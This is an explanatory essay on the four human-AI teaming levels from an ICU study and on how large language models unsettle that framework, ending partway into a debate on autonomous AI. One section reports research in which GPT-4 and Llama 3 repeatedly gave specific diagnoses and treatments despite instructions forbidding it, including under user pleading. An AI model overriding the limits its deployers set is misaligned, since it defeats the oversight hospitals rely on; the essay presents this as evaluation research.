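# Human-AI Teaming Levels in Clinical Care After Large Language Models

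## The four teaming levels and the study that assigned them

Human-AI teaming levels describe how clinicians and an AI system divide a clinical task. One set of four levels comes from research in intensive care units (ICUs). In *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024) asked data scientists which level suited each of six ICU tasks, and interviewed physicians and nurses about the same work. Nadine Bienefeld and Gudela Grote work in the management department of ETH Zurich, and Emanuela Keller works in intensive care medicine at the University Hospital Zurich. They wrote mainly for hospital managers and policy makers, who have to decide how much of a task to hand over to AI.

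The levels are:

- Level 1: AI brings no significant benefit, so people do the task.
- Level 2: AI augments human performance, and the task always needs a person.
- Level 3: AI could do the task alone, but human input makes it more reliable.
- Level 4: AI does the task without human input, and people step in only when something goes wrong.

Levels 2 and 3 can look the same in practice because in both cases a clinician reviews the software's output before it takes effect. The difference is whether the software could complete the task without the clinician. A level 2 system for prescribing might warn of a dangerous drug combination, but it could not choose the treatment. A level 3 system for documentation could write the whole note, which the physician then checks for mistakes.

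### Narrow predictors and language models

Most clinical AI models of the 2010s and early 2020s were narrow predictors, which take a fixed set of measurements and return one kind of answer. A typical example is an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that is easier to treat early. Developers collect the records of past patients, pick out measurements such as heart rate, temperature and blood values, and fit a model that uses them to estimate the risk that a patient will develop sepsis in the next few hours. The alarm sounds when that risk exceeds a set threshold. Testers can run the model on patients whose outcomes they know and count the missed cases and false alarms. The alarm cannot do other tasks, such as writing a discharge letter or answering a question from the patient's family.

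In an interview with Bienefeld and colleagues, one nurse said that some ICUs already use AI to predict sepsis. The nurse hoped AI would also be used to predict delirium, an acute confusion associated with a much higher death rate among ICU patients.

A large language model (LLM) works differently. Its developers take a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and train it on a very large body of text. The exercise is always the same: given the text so far, predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and training shifts the adjustable numbers so that the tokens that really came next get higher probabilities. For a text of n tokens, the model's overall probability is the product

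P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁),

where each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. To write a reply, the model starts from the user's text, draws one token from its probabilities, adds it to the text and computes again, until the reply is complete. Developers also train the model on sample answers and on ratings of its replies, so that it follows instructions instead of merely continuing a text.

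An LLM can do many clinical tasks without being built for each one. A physician can paste in a week of nursing notes and ask for a summary, then ask the same model for possible diagnoses, then for a letter to the family doctor. The wording can change between runs on the same notes, and testers have no single correct summary to count errors against. Many current models also accept images, and developers connect them to tools such as a patient-record system. An LLM-based system that uses such tools to carry out several steps with limited human input is called an agent. Generative AI is the broader term for systems that produce new text, images or other content.

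### Older scales of automation

Engineers were ranking degrees of automation long before hospitals had much AI. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who worked at MIT on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, published a scale of ten levels. At the lowest level, the human does everything. At successively higher levels, the computer suggests options, narrows them to one, carries it out if the human approves, and carries it out unless the human vetoes it in time. At the highest level, the computer decides and acts, and ignores the human.

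Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined this in 2000. They split a task into four functions (gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action, carrying it out) and argued that designers can automate each to a different degree. For example, a ward could fully automate the collection of blood pressure readings but leave the choice of drug almost entirely to a physician.

Both schemes treat control as passing from the human to the machine by degrees. Coactive design, which Matthew Johnson and colleagues described in 2014, starts instead from how people and machines depend on each other. For each piece of work, a designer asks whether a given party can do it alone, can do it but not with full reliability, can contribute but needs help, or cannot do it at all. The designer then asks what help from another party would add. People and machines must also be able to observe,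 predict and direct one another. The wording of level 3 in the ICU study, where AI could perform alone but human input raises reliability, closely matches this approach.

The published article cites the 2014 work, but *Human-AI Teaming in the ICU* (Bienefeld, Keller and Grote, 2023), the accepted manuscript of the same study, credits the levels in its results table to a 2018 paper by Johnson and two co-authors. The title of that paper describes a move from levels of automation to interdependencies. The manuscript also labels the four levels assisted, partial, conditional and high automation, terms readers may know from the classification of self-driving cars. The published table drops those labels. Bienefeld, Keller and Grote therefore drew on an approach that its inventors had contrasted with the older scales of automation, but they still gave their experts a four-level scale.

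In their review of the research field, *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023) criticize the levels of automation for neglecting the human side and for being too coarse to describe complex interaction. They reserve "teaming" for collaboration in which the parties depend on each other as much as possible and feel some social bond, which excludes levels 1 and 4. They also take four conditions from the US National Academies that are more useful for the clinic. People must be able to understand and anticipate what the system does, trust it to an appropriate degree, make accurate decisions with its output, and control it. The ICU study lists much the same conditions as requirements for levels 2 and 3.

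### How the study worked

The research had three parts. In the first, Bienefeld observed 30 morning shifts of eight and a half hours, about 255 hours in all, to find out what ICU staff actually do. She did not observe afternoons or nights. *AI Interventions to Alleviate Healthcare Shortages and Enhance Work Conditions*, a 2025 companion study by Bienefeld, Keller and Grote, adds that she spent five shifts in each of six ICUs, taking notes from about five feet away and asking questions when it suited. She analyzed the notes with COMPASS, a method for describing a workplace as a sociotechnical system, in which people, tools and organization shape each other. She identified six core tasks: monitoring patient data, documenting clinical information, analyzing medical data, prescribing medication or treatment, diagnostic decision-making, and interacting with patients. Two heads of ICU departments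 checked the analysis.

The second part was a Delphi survey, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds without knowing who gave which answer. After each round, the organizers send everyone the group's results and reasons, and each expert may keep or revise an answer. The rounds stop when agreement reaches the organizers' threshold. Researchers use the method mostly for forecasts and for questions with little hard evidence.

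Bienefeld and colleagues invited 20 data scientists from universities and health technology manufacturers, and 19 accepted. The experts were between 29 and 47 years old, with 8 to 21 years of professional experience, and came from the Americas, from Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and from the Asia-Pacific region without China. Each received a short description of the six tasks and a textbook definition of AI as machines that mimic human cognitive functions such as learning and problem-solving. They then answered two separate questions about each task:

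- Which of the four levels would be best for safe and effective teaming, from the standpoint of technical feasibility?
- Should AI augment or automate the task at all, once social and ethical considerations come in?

The panelists had to explain every answer in writing. The authors counted agreement above 70% as consensus, and the panel reached this on every task in the third round.

For the third part, the researchers interviewed 61 ICU clinicians (25 physicians and 36 nurses) for 60 to 90 minutes each, asking how they envisioned working with AI and who should hold control and accountability. They then sorted the transcripts into themes. The abstract suggests that clinicians took part in the Delphi survey and chose levels, but the methods section describes only interviews with them, and the results contain no count of their preferences. The reported agreement between the two groups on a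 level is therefore between a Delphi vote and the researchers' interpretation of the interviews. No patients took part in the study.

### What the experts chose

| Task | Level chosen | Agreement, round 1 | Agreement, round 3 | Should AI be used? (yes / no) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring patient data | 4 | 63.6% | 72.7% | 92% / 8% |
| Documenting clinical information | 3 | 90.1% | 90.1% | 100% / 0% |
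| Analyzing medical data | 3 | 81.8% | 100% | 92% / 8% |
| Prescribing medication or treatment | 2 | 81.8% | 90.1% | 92% / 8% |
| Diagnostic decision-making | 2 | 81.8% | 90.1% | 53% / 47% |
| Interacting with patients | 1 | 90.1% | 90.1% | 0% / 100% |

Monitoring was the only task that the panel gave to AI outright. One expert compared it to weather forecasting, because there are too many data points for a person and nobody can watch a screen at all times. The minority that preferred level 3 wanted a human on hand for obvious mistakes. Clinicians liked the idea of automatic monitoring, but only if the system was good enough to leave unattended. A nurse explained that staff still do the monitoring themselves with existing systems, so the AI doubles the effort and leaves less time for the patient.

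Nobody objected to AI for documentation. Physicians called documentation their most time-consuming task, and one senior physician described residents staying for hours after their shift to finish paperwork. For the analysis of medical data, agreement rose to 100% after some experts changed their answers. One of the last to switch moved from level 4 to level 3 but still thought that software could produce draft reports fully automatically. This expert reasoned that level 3 was right if human sense-making counts as "assistance", so the agreement was more about the meaning of that word than about what machines can do.

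The experts' reasons for keeping prescribing at level 2 were only partly technical. One thought that algorithmic prescriptions had already become extremely accurate, but still wanted a professional to approve each one because mistakes can be so serious. Another argued that AI would never prescribe without a human in the loop because software does not take legal liability. The survey had separate questions about the level from a technical standpoint and about ethics, but the experts mixed the two in their explanations. Better software would therefore weaken the case for level 2 where it rests on poor accuracy, but not where it rests on liability.

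For diagnosis, 90.1% of the panel settled on level 2, and one expert called current systems far too narrow for anything more. Yet 47% thought that AI should stay out of diagnostic decisions even if it could help. Some pointed to unsolved problems of bias, transparency and equity. Others believed that diagnosis is the core of being a doctor and that AI would take away the reason people choose the profession. The clinicians did not share this second worry. According to Bienefeld and colleagues, none of them was concerned about status, and all of them wanted AI support in diagnosis provided they kept the final decision. They did not mention algorithmic bias either, but they did worry about standardization. A nurse pointed out that one patient feels fine at a blood pressure that makes another collapse.

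Every data scientist opposed having AI handle conversations with patients, even if it became feasible. Clinicians agreed, and many hoped AI would take over other work so they could spend more time at the bedside.

### The decision flowchart

The study includes a flowchart, based on these results and earlier research on automation, for hospitals that want to choose a level for another task or system. The choice depends on reliability, interpretability, accountability, and ethical or social concerns. Interpretability is how well a clinician can understand why a system gave an output and judge it against the patient's situation. The data scientists asked for transparent systems, but the clinicians were content with interpretable results and compared themselves to drivers who do not know how the engine works.

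The recommendations run as follows:

- If the system is near perfectly reliable and raises no ethical or social concerns, use level 4.
- If it is not that reliable, but clinicians can interpret it, use level 2 or 3.
- If it is neither that reliable nor interpretable, level 2 or 3 is still possible, but only if someone other than the clinician is accountable for the outcome.
- If it is neither reliable nor interpretable and the clinician remains accountable, stay at level 1 or do not use AI.

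The question of ethical and social concerns applies whatever the technology can do, which is how conversation with patients ends up at level 1.

In the first branch, clinicians cannot understand a system, predict it or influence it. Bienefeld and colleagues advise that if such a system performs at or above human reliability, hospitals should consider moving it up to level 4. Many readers will find this backwards, because more supervision would seem to be the cautious response.

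Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system is wrong in 1% of cases and a physician working alone is wrong in 5%. If the physician can tell which outputs are wrong, supervision helps. But if the output is opaque, the physician will override right and wrong answers more or less at random, and each override replaces a 1% risk of error with a 5% risk. The physician then makes the results worse and is blamed for them. As practical evidence from aviation, the paper cites the crash of Air France flight 447 as an example of how hard it is for people to move from flying by hand to supervising a machine. In the companion study, Bienefeld and colleagues describe the "out of the loop" problem, in which operators of automated systems become steadily less able to notice a fault and react to it. A human supervisor who has lost that ability adds little safety. The paper also accepts that where clinicians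 lack control, legal responsibility would have to shift to another party, such as the company that provides the AI.

The argument holds only if the hospital knows how reliable the system is, and the article is inconsistent about how much reliability is enough. The standard is "near perfect" performance in the account of the flowchart and performance at or beyond human level in the abstract, while the list of policy implications treats the two as the same. But if physicians misjudge one case in ten, a system that also misjudges one in ten has reached human level and is still far from near perfect. The definition of level 4 is also a problem because it keeps people as troubleshooters. Clinicians who cannot understand or influence a system are poorly placed to rescue a patient when it fails, and they will have had less practice. The article recognizes the danger of deskilling, the loss of a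 skill because a machine does the work, but leaves open how clinicians would keep the expertise to check a system that diagnoses better than they do.

### How many experts stand behind the percentages

The panel had 19 members, but the percentages reported for the levels fit 11 voters. The figures of 63.6%, 72.7% and 81.8% match seven, eight and nine votes out of 11, and no other panel of 20 or fewer could produce them. The article also equates one expert with 9.1% and two with 18.2%, which fits 11 voters. Ten votes out of 11 would be 90.9%, so the 90.1% that appears throughout the table is probably a slip. Agreement on the analysis of medical data rose from 81.8% to 100%, which the article attributes to two experts changing their answers. That rise equals two votes out of 11, but would have taken three or four out of 19.

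The questions on whether AI should be used seem to have had different numbers of respondents again. For monitoring, the article reports "all but one" expert as 92%, which means 12 or 13 respondents. The 53% to 47% split on diagnosis fits a ten-to-nine vote of the full panel, though 15 or 17 respondents would round to the same percentages. The article also quotes 13 different experts by code number, so more than 11 people must have answered at least one question.

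All of this is inference from arithmetic. Bienefeld and colleagues report 19 participants and no dropouts, and the accepted manuscript has the same percentages, so typesetting did not cause the mismatch. Some experts may have skipped questions, or the percentages may cover a subgroup that the paper does not describe. But if 11 is the right number, the consensus on monitoring looks thin. Seven experts chose level 4 in the first two rounds, which is below the 70% threshold, and eight chose it in the third. One changed vote would then have produced the study's only recommendation for full automation, and those eight experts would be 42% of the panel of 19.

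Critics of the Delphi method worry about late changes of this kind, and the study discusses their objections. Anonymity is meant to free experts from the pressure to give a respectable answer, but it may also encourage hasty answers, since nobody has to defend a view in person. Feedback between rounds can push outliers toward the majority without changing what they believe. As a safeguard, the study asked for written reasons. It also follows an earlier methodologist, Hugh McKenna, in treating consensus as a way to structure a discussion and not as the one correct answer. The other results are more robust than the one on monitoring, since they began above 80% and stayed there.

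### When the survey took place, and what the authors said about generative AI

Neither the article nor the accepted manuscript dates the survey rounds, but they fairly clearly took place between July 2020 and June 2023. Bienefeld and colleagues found experts partly through a newsletter that they cite as of July 2020. Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2023) submitted the earliest version of the abstract, in *Human-AI Teaming in Intensive Care*, on June 20, 2023, and it already reports the finished consensus. It does not mention interviews with clinicians, which they apparently added to the paper later. According to the journal, Bienefeld and colleagues received the reviewers' comments in March 2024 and submitted a revision in May, and the article appeared on July 22, 2024.

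The data scientists therefore probably voted between mid-2020 and mid-2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought LLMs to a wide public, in November 2022, so some or all of the voting may have come before it. The experts' comments in the article also suggest this, since they mention self-driving cars, recommendation engines and systems too narrow for diagnosis, but never language models.

The authors addressed generative AI in their discussion section, after the survey had ended. They expected that documentation and medical data analysis could benefit from more automation than the panel had chosen, but with new ethical and security risks. They noted that models combining text, images, code and video may soon not be limited to single tasks, and gave the example of a system that writes clinical documentation by analyzing laboratory results, images and the patient's history together. They wrote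 that such systems make mistakes but can correct themselves when prompted.

They upheld the panel's refusal on conversation with patients, though they found it intriguing that physicians had rated a chatbot's written replies as more empathetic than those of doctors. They thought generative AI could instead help behind the scenes by preparing a clinician for a difficult conversation or simulating the questions a patient might ask. They also called for policy on in-context learning, the ability of an LLM to adapt to instructions and examples in its input without retraining. This ability complicates regulation because a product's behavior can change depending on what a user types.

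The authors did not revise any level in response to these remarks. They acknowledged that expert assessments may change as AI develops, and recommended regularly asking the same questions of a panel that includes clinicians and perhaps insurers and hospital managers. Cecconi (2025) has since published a call to action from a different panel of intensive care physicians, data scientists and AI researchers.

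## Which assumptions of the framework language models unsettle

Bienefeld and colleagues left all six levels unchanged when they discussed generative AI. Those levels rest on five working assumptions, which the article never lists but which its survey questions require:

- Clinical work divides into separate tasks, and each task can have its own level.
- A system has one reliability figure for each task.
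- The system behaves the same way after testing as it did during testing.
- The user receives a bounded output, such as a risk score, and can check it.
- People decide how far the system's role extends.

A sepsis alarm meets all five reasonably well. An LLM strains each of them, some more than others.

### Separate tasks, each with its own level

When a product does only one job, the level assigned to that job also applies to the whole product. At Chi Mei Medical Center in Taiwan, a machine learning model advises staff on when to take a patient off the ventilator. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (Hadweh, Niset and colleagues, 2025) reports that patients whose care the model guided spent 21 fewer hours on ventilation than patients under standard care. The model cannot write notes, so the hospital never had to decide how much autonomy it should have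 in writing them.

LLMs have no such natural boundary. *Bridging the gap*, a guide to introducing them in health care, compares an LLM to a Swiss army knife. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, says in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) that one foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks, could power both a product that finds tumor tissue in a biopsy image and a chatbot that discusses the pathology report. Under European device law, a manufacturer is expected to define and estimate a product's risks, and *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that the general capabilities of LLMs conflict with that process.

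Agents combine several tasks in a single job. As Zhu, Tian and colleagues explain in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a conventional model turns an input into an output in one pass. An agent keeps the patient's history in memory and adjusts each step to the result of the last. In one consultation, an agent might read a CT scan, compare it with earlier scans, write the report and flag follow-up, which covers data analysis, diagnosis and documentation.

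Clinical tasks were never fully separate, since physicians have always put diagnoses in their notes and used old notes to make new diagnoses. In *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), an interview study about agents in health care, one participant warned that AI-written patient histories would eventually do severe harm if they entered permanent records without human oversight. The panel chose level 3 for documentation, which protects patients from this harm only if someone actually reads the drafts.

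### One reliability figure for each task

To follow the flowchart, a hospital has to decide whether a system is near perfectly reliable, so it needs a reliability figure. For a narrow predictor, testers can get one by running the model on past patients' data. The FDA notes that people generally consider such models reproducible, even when nobody can fully explain them.

The figure was already less solid than it looked, because an alarm's reliability depended on the product, the hospital and the staff's response. Independent testers found that the Epic Sepsis Model, which many hospitals had installed, caught only 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alarms were for patients who had sepsis. A study of another sepsis alarm, TREWS, covered more than 590,000 patient encounters. Hadweh and colleagues report that in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on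 its alerts within three hours than when alerts went unaddressed. But a hospital could still test an alarm on its own patients and get a usable estimate of its reliability.

This is harder to do for an LLM, partly because its answers vary. The model picks each token partly by chance, and one different word near the start can lead to a different conclusion. For this reason, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) put every question to two LLMs five times in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*. When they asked Meta's Llama 3 for preventive advice about the same psychiatric case, three of the five replies began with specific recommendations that the instructions had forbidden, and the system then replaced the text with a refusal.

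Developers can remove most of this randomness by making the model always pick the most probable token. The answer still depends on wording and context, as the National Law Review points out. If one physician asks "Is this pneumonia?" and another asks "Why does he need more oxygen?", they may get different answers from the same record.

Open-ended input causes a further problem. Overall reliability is an average across the kinds of request a system receives:

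R = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₖrₖ,

where each p is the share of requests of one kind and each r is the system's accuracy on that kind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an LLM is right in 99% of routine cases and 80% of transplant cases. On a ward where 5% of requests concern transplants, its overall reliability is about 98%. On a ward where 40% do, it is about 91%, although the model is identical. Testers of an alarm can estimate these shares from patient records. Users of an LLM keep inventing new kinds of request, for which nobody has measured the accuracy. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It concedes that "it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input", in a passage that Digital Health Insights quotes in *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026).

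When an agent works in several steps, errors can accumulate. If each of five steps is right 98% of the time, errors are independent and no later step corrects an earlier one, then the whole job is right about 90% of the time (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904). Average accuracy also doesn't show which errors matter. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026) warn in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* that a system with acceptable average quality can still be dangerous if its worst errors fall on high-risk patients.

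### Behavior that stays fixed after testing

Developers of a narrow predictor can freeze the model before release. If they change it later, EU and UK device rules call for a structured update with risk assessment and validation, according to *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. A hospital could therefore test a version, choose a teaming level and keep both until the next announced update. A frozen model can still lose accuracy as patients change, and early ICU mortality scores needed periodic recalibration for this reason. Regular checks can detect this kind of slow decline.

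The FDA notes that the company selling an LLM product is usually not the one that developed the model inside it, and that these models may change rapidly and often. When the model's developer updates it, the product can behave differently even though its seller has changed nothing.

The seller can also alter the tool's behavior without touching the model, for example by rewriting the standing instructions sent with each request or changing which documents the tool looks up. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary of the discussion paper, lists such changes among the reasons generative AI is hard to regulate. Lenz adds in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that US quality rules require new checks after a design change, but the performance of generative AI may drift without a distinct change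 to trigger them.

A teaming level for an LLM should therefore specify the model version and a date. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a single evaluation before deployment soon becomes outdated, and recommends retesting whenever the model, a connected tool or a relevant policy changes. Some suppliers let customers stay on a fixed version, which solves much of the problem until they retire it.

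### An output small enough to check

A sepsis alarm signals one thing, possible sepsis, and the nurse who hears it can judge whether that is plausible by looking at the patient, the blood pressure and the latest laboratory values. The flowchart's question about interpretability fits this situation well.

A page of text can make dozens of claims, and any of them can be wrong while the rest are right. An omission, such as a missing allergy, leaves nothing on the page to notice, so clinicians have to go back to the record to find it, which is the work the software was meant to spare them. Zabolotnii and colleagues cite research in which physicians still spent considerable time verifying well-written AI reports because they remained accountable for them. Fabrications are particularly dangerous because they can look authentic.

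However, bounded outputs are not always easier to judge. A risk score of 0.7 comes without reasons, and Hadweh and colleagues describe the common methods for explaining such scores as often unreliable or misleading. But anyone with the ventilator data can check the sentence "Oxygen went from 40% to 60% overnight." Each line of LLM text is often easy to check, but checking the whole text is laborious, and the flowchart does not distinguish between these two kinds of checking.

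### People set the limits of the system's role

A sepsis alarm assigned to level 2 cannot start prescribing, because that limit is built into the product. With an LLM, part of the limit is usually a written instruction, which the model processes as additional text. The instruction makes some replies less likely but does not rule them out.

Weissman and colleagues tested how well language models keep to such a limit. They instructed May 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama 3 to support clinicians' judgment without directing it, and explained that giving a specific diagnosis or treatment would break this rule, especially in an emergency. They described emergencies from five specialties, including a cardiac arrest and a case of sepsis. GPT-4 broke the rule in every reply and Llama 3 in 52%. When the user pleaded that they were "just an intern" who did not know what to do, the rates were 80% and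 36%, respectively.

Both models are now old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. The test also put the rule in conflict with the patient's apparent interest, since a model that obeyed it by withholding advice during a cardiac arrest might have done harm. The researchers judged all the advice clinically appropriate, but their table lists aspirin as Llama 3's suggestion for both anaphylaxis and opioid overdose, and aspirin treats neither. Still, the experiment shows that an instruction alone did not keep these models in their role.

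Users also extend the tool's role. A physician might ask for a summary, then possible causes, then a dose. Each request follows naturally from the one before, and nobody has decided that the tool should help with prescribing. Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA shares this concern about conversations that become more directive as they go on.

It is easier to limit what a system does than what it writes. An agent without access to the ordering system cannot place an order, whatever it is asked. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) bases a scale on this point. Under this scale, the organization sets the agent's allowed autonomy by how much accountability it is willing to accept, and considers the agent's abilities separately.

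### A progress note that covers four tasks

Suppose a patient has been on a ventilator for five days. An LLM tool reads the ventilator data, laboratory values and the morning's chest X-ray, and drafts the daily progress note. This table compares lines from the invented draft with the levels the panel chose.

| Line in the draft | ICU task | Level chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen went from 40% to 60% overnight. Temperature 38.6°C. | Documenting clinical information | 3 |
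| White cell count rising. New shadow in the right lower lung. | Analyzing medical data | 3 |
| Probable pneumonia. | Diagnostic decision-making | 2 |
| Start piperacillin-tazobactam (an antibiotic). | Prescribing medication or treatment | 2 |

Putting the whole note at level 3 gives the tool more autonomy in diagnosis and prescribing than the panel accepted. At level 2, the physician has to judge a list of ventilator settings as independently as the choice of antibiotic. Level 2 also would not satisfy the 47% of experts who wanted AI kept out of diagnosis, because the physician may read "probable pneumonia" before forming an opinion.

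The parts of the note also affect each other. If the patient has retained three liters of fluid, that could explain the shadow on the X-ray and some of the extra need for oxygen. A draft that omits the fluid balance may contain no false sentence, but it makes pneumonia look more certain than it is, so a documentation error causes a diagnostic one. Once the physician signs the note, the next day's draft may start from a record in which pneumonia is an established fact.

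The progress note is equally hard to place in a framework that intensive care and informatics specialists wrote for LLMs. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* (Devanand, Verghese and colleagues, 2026) sorts uses into three tiers by the harm an error could do, whether clinicians could reverse it, and how much clinical judgment the output needs. Drafting documents is in the lowest tier, summarizing complex cases for ward rounds is in the middle tier, and recommending diagnoses and drug doses is in the highest, which the authors would restrict to research and controlled pilots. The progress note has elements of all three. The six authors chose the tiers through discussion and present them as proposals that still need testing.

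### Three possible repairs

The simplest fix is to give each note the strictest level that applies to any of its lines, so that one line at level 2 puts the whole note at level 2. This rule is easy to remember, and nobody has to sort the lines. But clinical notes nearly always contain some interpretation, so almost all documentation would move to level 2, and hospitals would lose much of the time saving that made documentation the panel's most popular use of AI.

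Developers could instead split the note so that the tool fills in the measurements and either leaves the assessment and plan to the physician or shows its own suggestions only after the physician has written an assessment. Zabolotnii and colleagues propose a related division inside the software, in which fixed rules handle the logic that must be predictable, an LLM checks it against the patient's context, and findings with serious consequences get additional verification.

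Splitting the note keeps the automation where the panel wanted it, but description and diagnosis are hard to separate. "New shadow, consistent with infection" describes a finding and partly diagnoses it. Someone has to sort such sentences, and the experiment with GPT-4 and Llama 3 gives little reason to rely on instructing the model to do it. Splitting the note also wouldn't restore the missing fluid balance.

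The level can also apply to the action that follows. The draft may then contain a diagnosis and an antibiotic, but it enters the record only when a physician signs it, and the drug order waits for separate review. In *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025), supervised agents may prepare orders, messages and referrals, but a clinician must independently review each one before it takes effect. *Separating Capability from Permission* also allows a supervised agent to act without explicit approval if people can undo the action or other safeguards limit the damage. Saving an editable draft could then be at level 3 while the antibiotic order stays at level 2.

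This approach is weak because text can influence a physician before any action takes place. A physician who has read "probable pneumonia" may stop looking for excess fluid, which would be automation bias. The system would still log the order as properly reviewed.

Attaching levels to actions is nevertheless the most practical fix, because software can enforce the levels whatever the model writes. Extra checks on any line that contains a diagnosis or a drug make it work better. The strictest-level rule still makes sense where the hospital cannot control the next step, for example when staff copy text by hand from a general chatbot.

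### What the framework can absorb

A defender of the framework could accept all of this and reply that a hospital can still ask the flowchart's questions about an LLM. The progress-note tool is not near-perfectly reliable, but a clinician can interpret the draft if each line links to its source, so the flowchart's recommendation is level 2 or 3. That answer is sensible, but it leaves open which level applies to which line. Dividing the note into smaller pieces also suits coactive design, which examines each piece of work separately. Bienefeld and colleagues also called for frequent reassessment and, after installation, continuous monitoring of how well clinicians and AI work together.

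This reply works better for the procedure than for the six assignments. The flowchart requires a judgment about reliability but does not explain how to make one when the input is open-ended. Reassessment by Delphi survey is also slow. More than a year passed between the study's first submission and its publication, and a supplier can update a model several times in that period. Hospitals would need tests they can repeat within days, while expert panels concentrate on questions of value, such as whether AI belongs in diagnosis at all.

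The assumption that humans control the system's role holds up best of the five, provided that software enforces the limits on what the system can do. Dividing work into separate tasks is still a good way to describe clinical responsibility, since a prescription needs more scrutiny than a temperature reading, but it no longer describes products. A reliability figure is still useful if it specifies the use, the patients and the model version. Hospitals now have to secure fixed behavior from their suppliers. Output is bounded only where developers restrict it, for example by making the model fill in a form with set fields.

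## The case for clinician control and the case for autonomous AI

A hospital that assigns each action a teaming level still has to decide how high the levels should go. In August 2026, two groups gave opposite answers within days of each other. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' association, argued that physicians must stay in charge however capable the software becomes. Four authors in *JAMA*, which the AMA publishes, argued that AI working alone would soon do some tasks better than physicians who use AI.

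### Clinician control

The AMA set out its position in *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), a framework it developed with support from the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), a nonprofit organization for digital health. The framework separates tasks from responsibilities. Tasks can pass to nurses, patients or software, and the AMA denies any wish "to preserve every task physicians perform today." Five responsibilities stay with physicians:

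- keeping patients' trust through human connection
- exercising clinical judgment
- leading changes in medical practice
- overseeing the responsible use of technology
- advancing the profession, which includes training new physicians

Clinical judgment matters most for the teaming levels. The AMA accepts that software can generate information and find patterns, but holds that the physician then has to combine the evidence with the patient's circumstances and goals, and choose between competing risks. It therefore sees judgment as more important as software takes over more information processing. Physicians who supervise AI also need expertise that does not depend on it, so the AMA wants medical education to protect that expertise.

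In an interview for *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026), John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, doubted that anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in the emergency room. He also doubted that performing a diagnostic test counts as practicing medicine.

The framework assigns no tasks to physicians or machines. In *Defining the physician's role in the digital and AI era of medicine*, the AMA describes it as a foundation for later work rather than detailed guidance. The companion document, *A Shared Roadmap for Defining the Physician's Role*, calls for "physician-led care", which could mean that a physician reviews every order or only that a physician heads the department whose software issues the orders. The organizers also took physicians' central role for granted. In the agenda for a preparatory meeting in May, DiMe (2026) asked participants to articulate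 physicians' "non-delegable responsibilities" and to clarify how judgment, accountability and trust remain central, without asking whether they should.

In a 2026 commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School accept that AI can already match or beat physicians at diagnosing from written cases and health records (summarized by UVA Research News in *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*, 2026). They are concerned about the next step, choosing tests, treatments and follow-up for a particular person. Guidelines and trials reflect the patients researchers studied, but an individual patient may have several illnesses at once or want a different outcome from the one the trial measured. Good physicians therefore often depart from the technically correct answer, and "someone must answer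 for that deviation."

An invented case shows why this argument does not need AI to be the weaker diagnostician. Suppose an AI system establishes with certainty that an 84-year-old woman has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. A blood thinner would lower her yearly risk of a stroke from 5% to 2%, but raise her risk of serious bleeding from 1% to 3%. She should take it if

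3 × S > 2 × B,

where S is how bad a stroke would be for her and B is how bad a serious bleed would be. If she fears both equally, she should take the drug. If she fears bleeding twice as much, the left side is 3 and the right side is 4, and she should decline it. The diagnosis was certain from the start, so better diagnosis cannot change the answer.

An LLM could ask her how she feels about each outcome and do the same calculation, so Parsons and Rodman need more than the observation that patients differ. They argue that the clinician's lasting role is to be accountable, which means accepting the risk of acting under uncertainty and answering for what follows. Such a clinician, they argue, weighs options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". An AI would have no stake in the result even if it always recommended the better treatment. A clinician who expects to see the patient again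 also considers which choice would preserve the relationship if things go badly.

This standard is hard for clinicians to meet too. Parsons and Rodman write that ownership is real only when the clinician "still reasons about the decision". A physician who signs forty AI-drafted treatment plans in one morning carries the legal risk without reasoning about each decision. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, has asked whether it is fair to make a physician answer for a system that was right the last 20 times, as Robert Wachter recounts in Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026). The claim that a personal stake improves decisions is also open to doubt, because fear of blame can lead physicians to order needless tests, and the patient has a larger stake than any physician.

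### Autonomous AI

The *JAMA* essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, is by Ezekiel Emanuel, an oncologist and bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania; Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow there; the investor Vinod Khosla; and his son Neal Khosla, who runs the online primary care company Curai Health. Emanuel came to this view after years of dismissing Vinod Khosla's prediction that AI would do 85% of doctors' work by 2035, according to *IA autonoma in medicina*, an article on the Italian news site TecnoAndroid.

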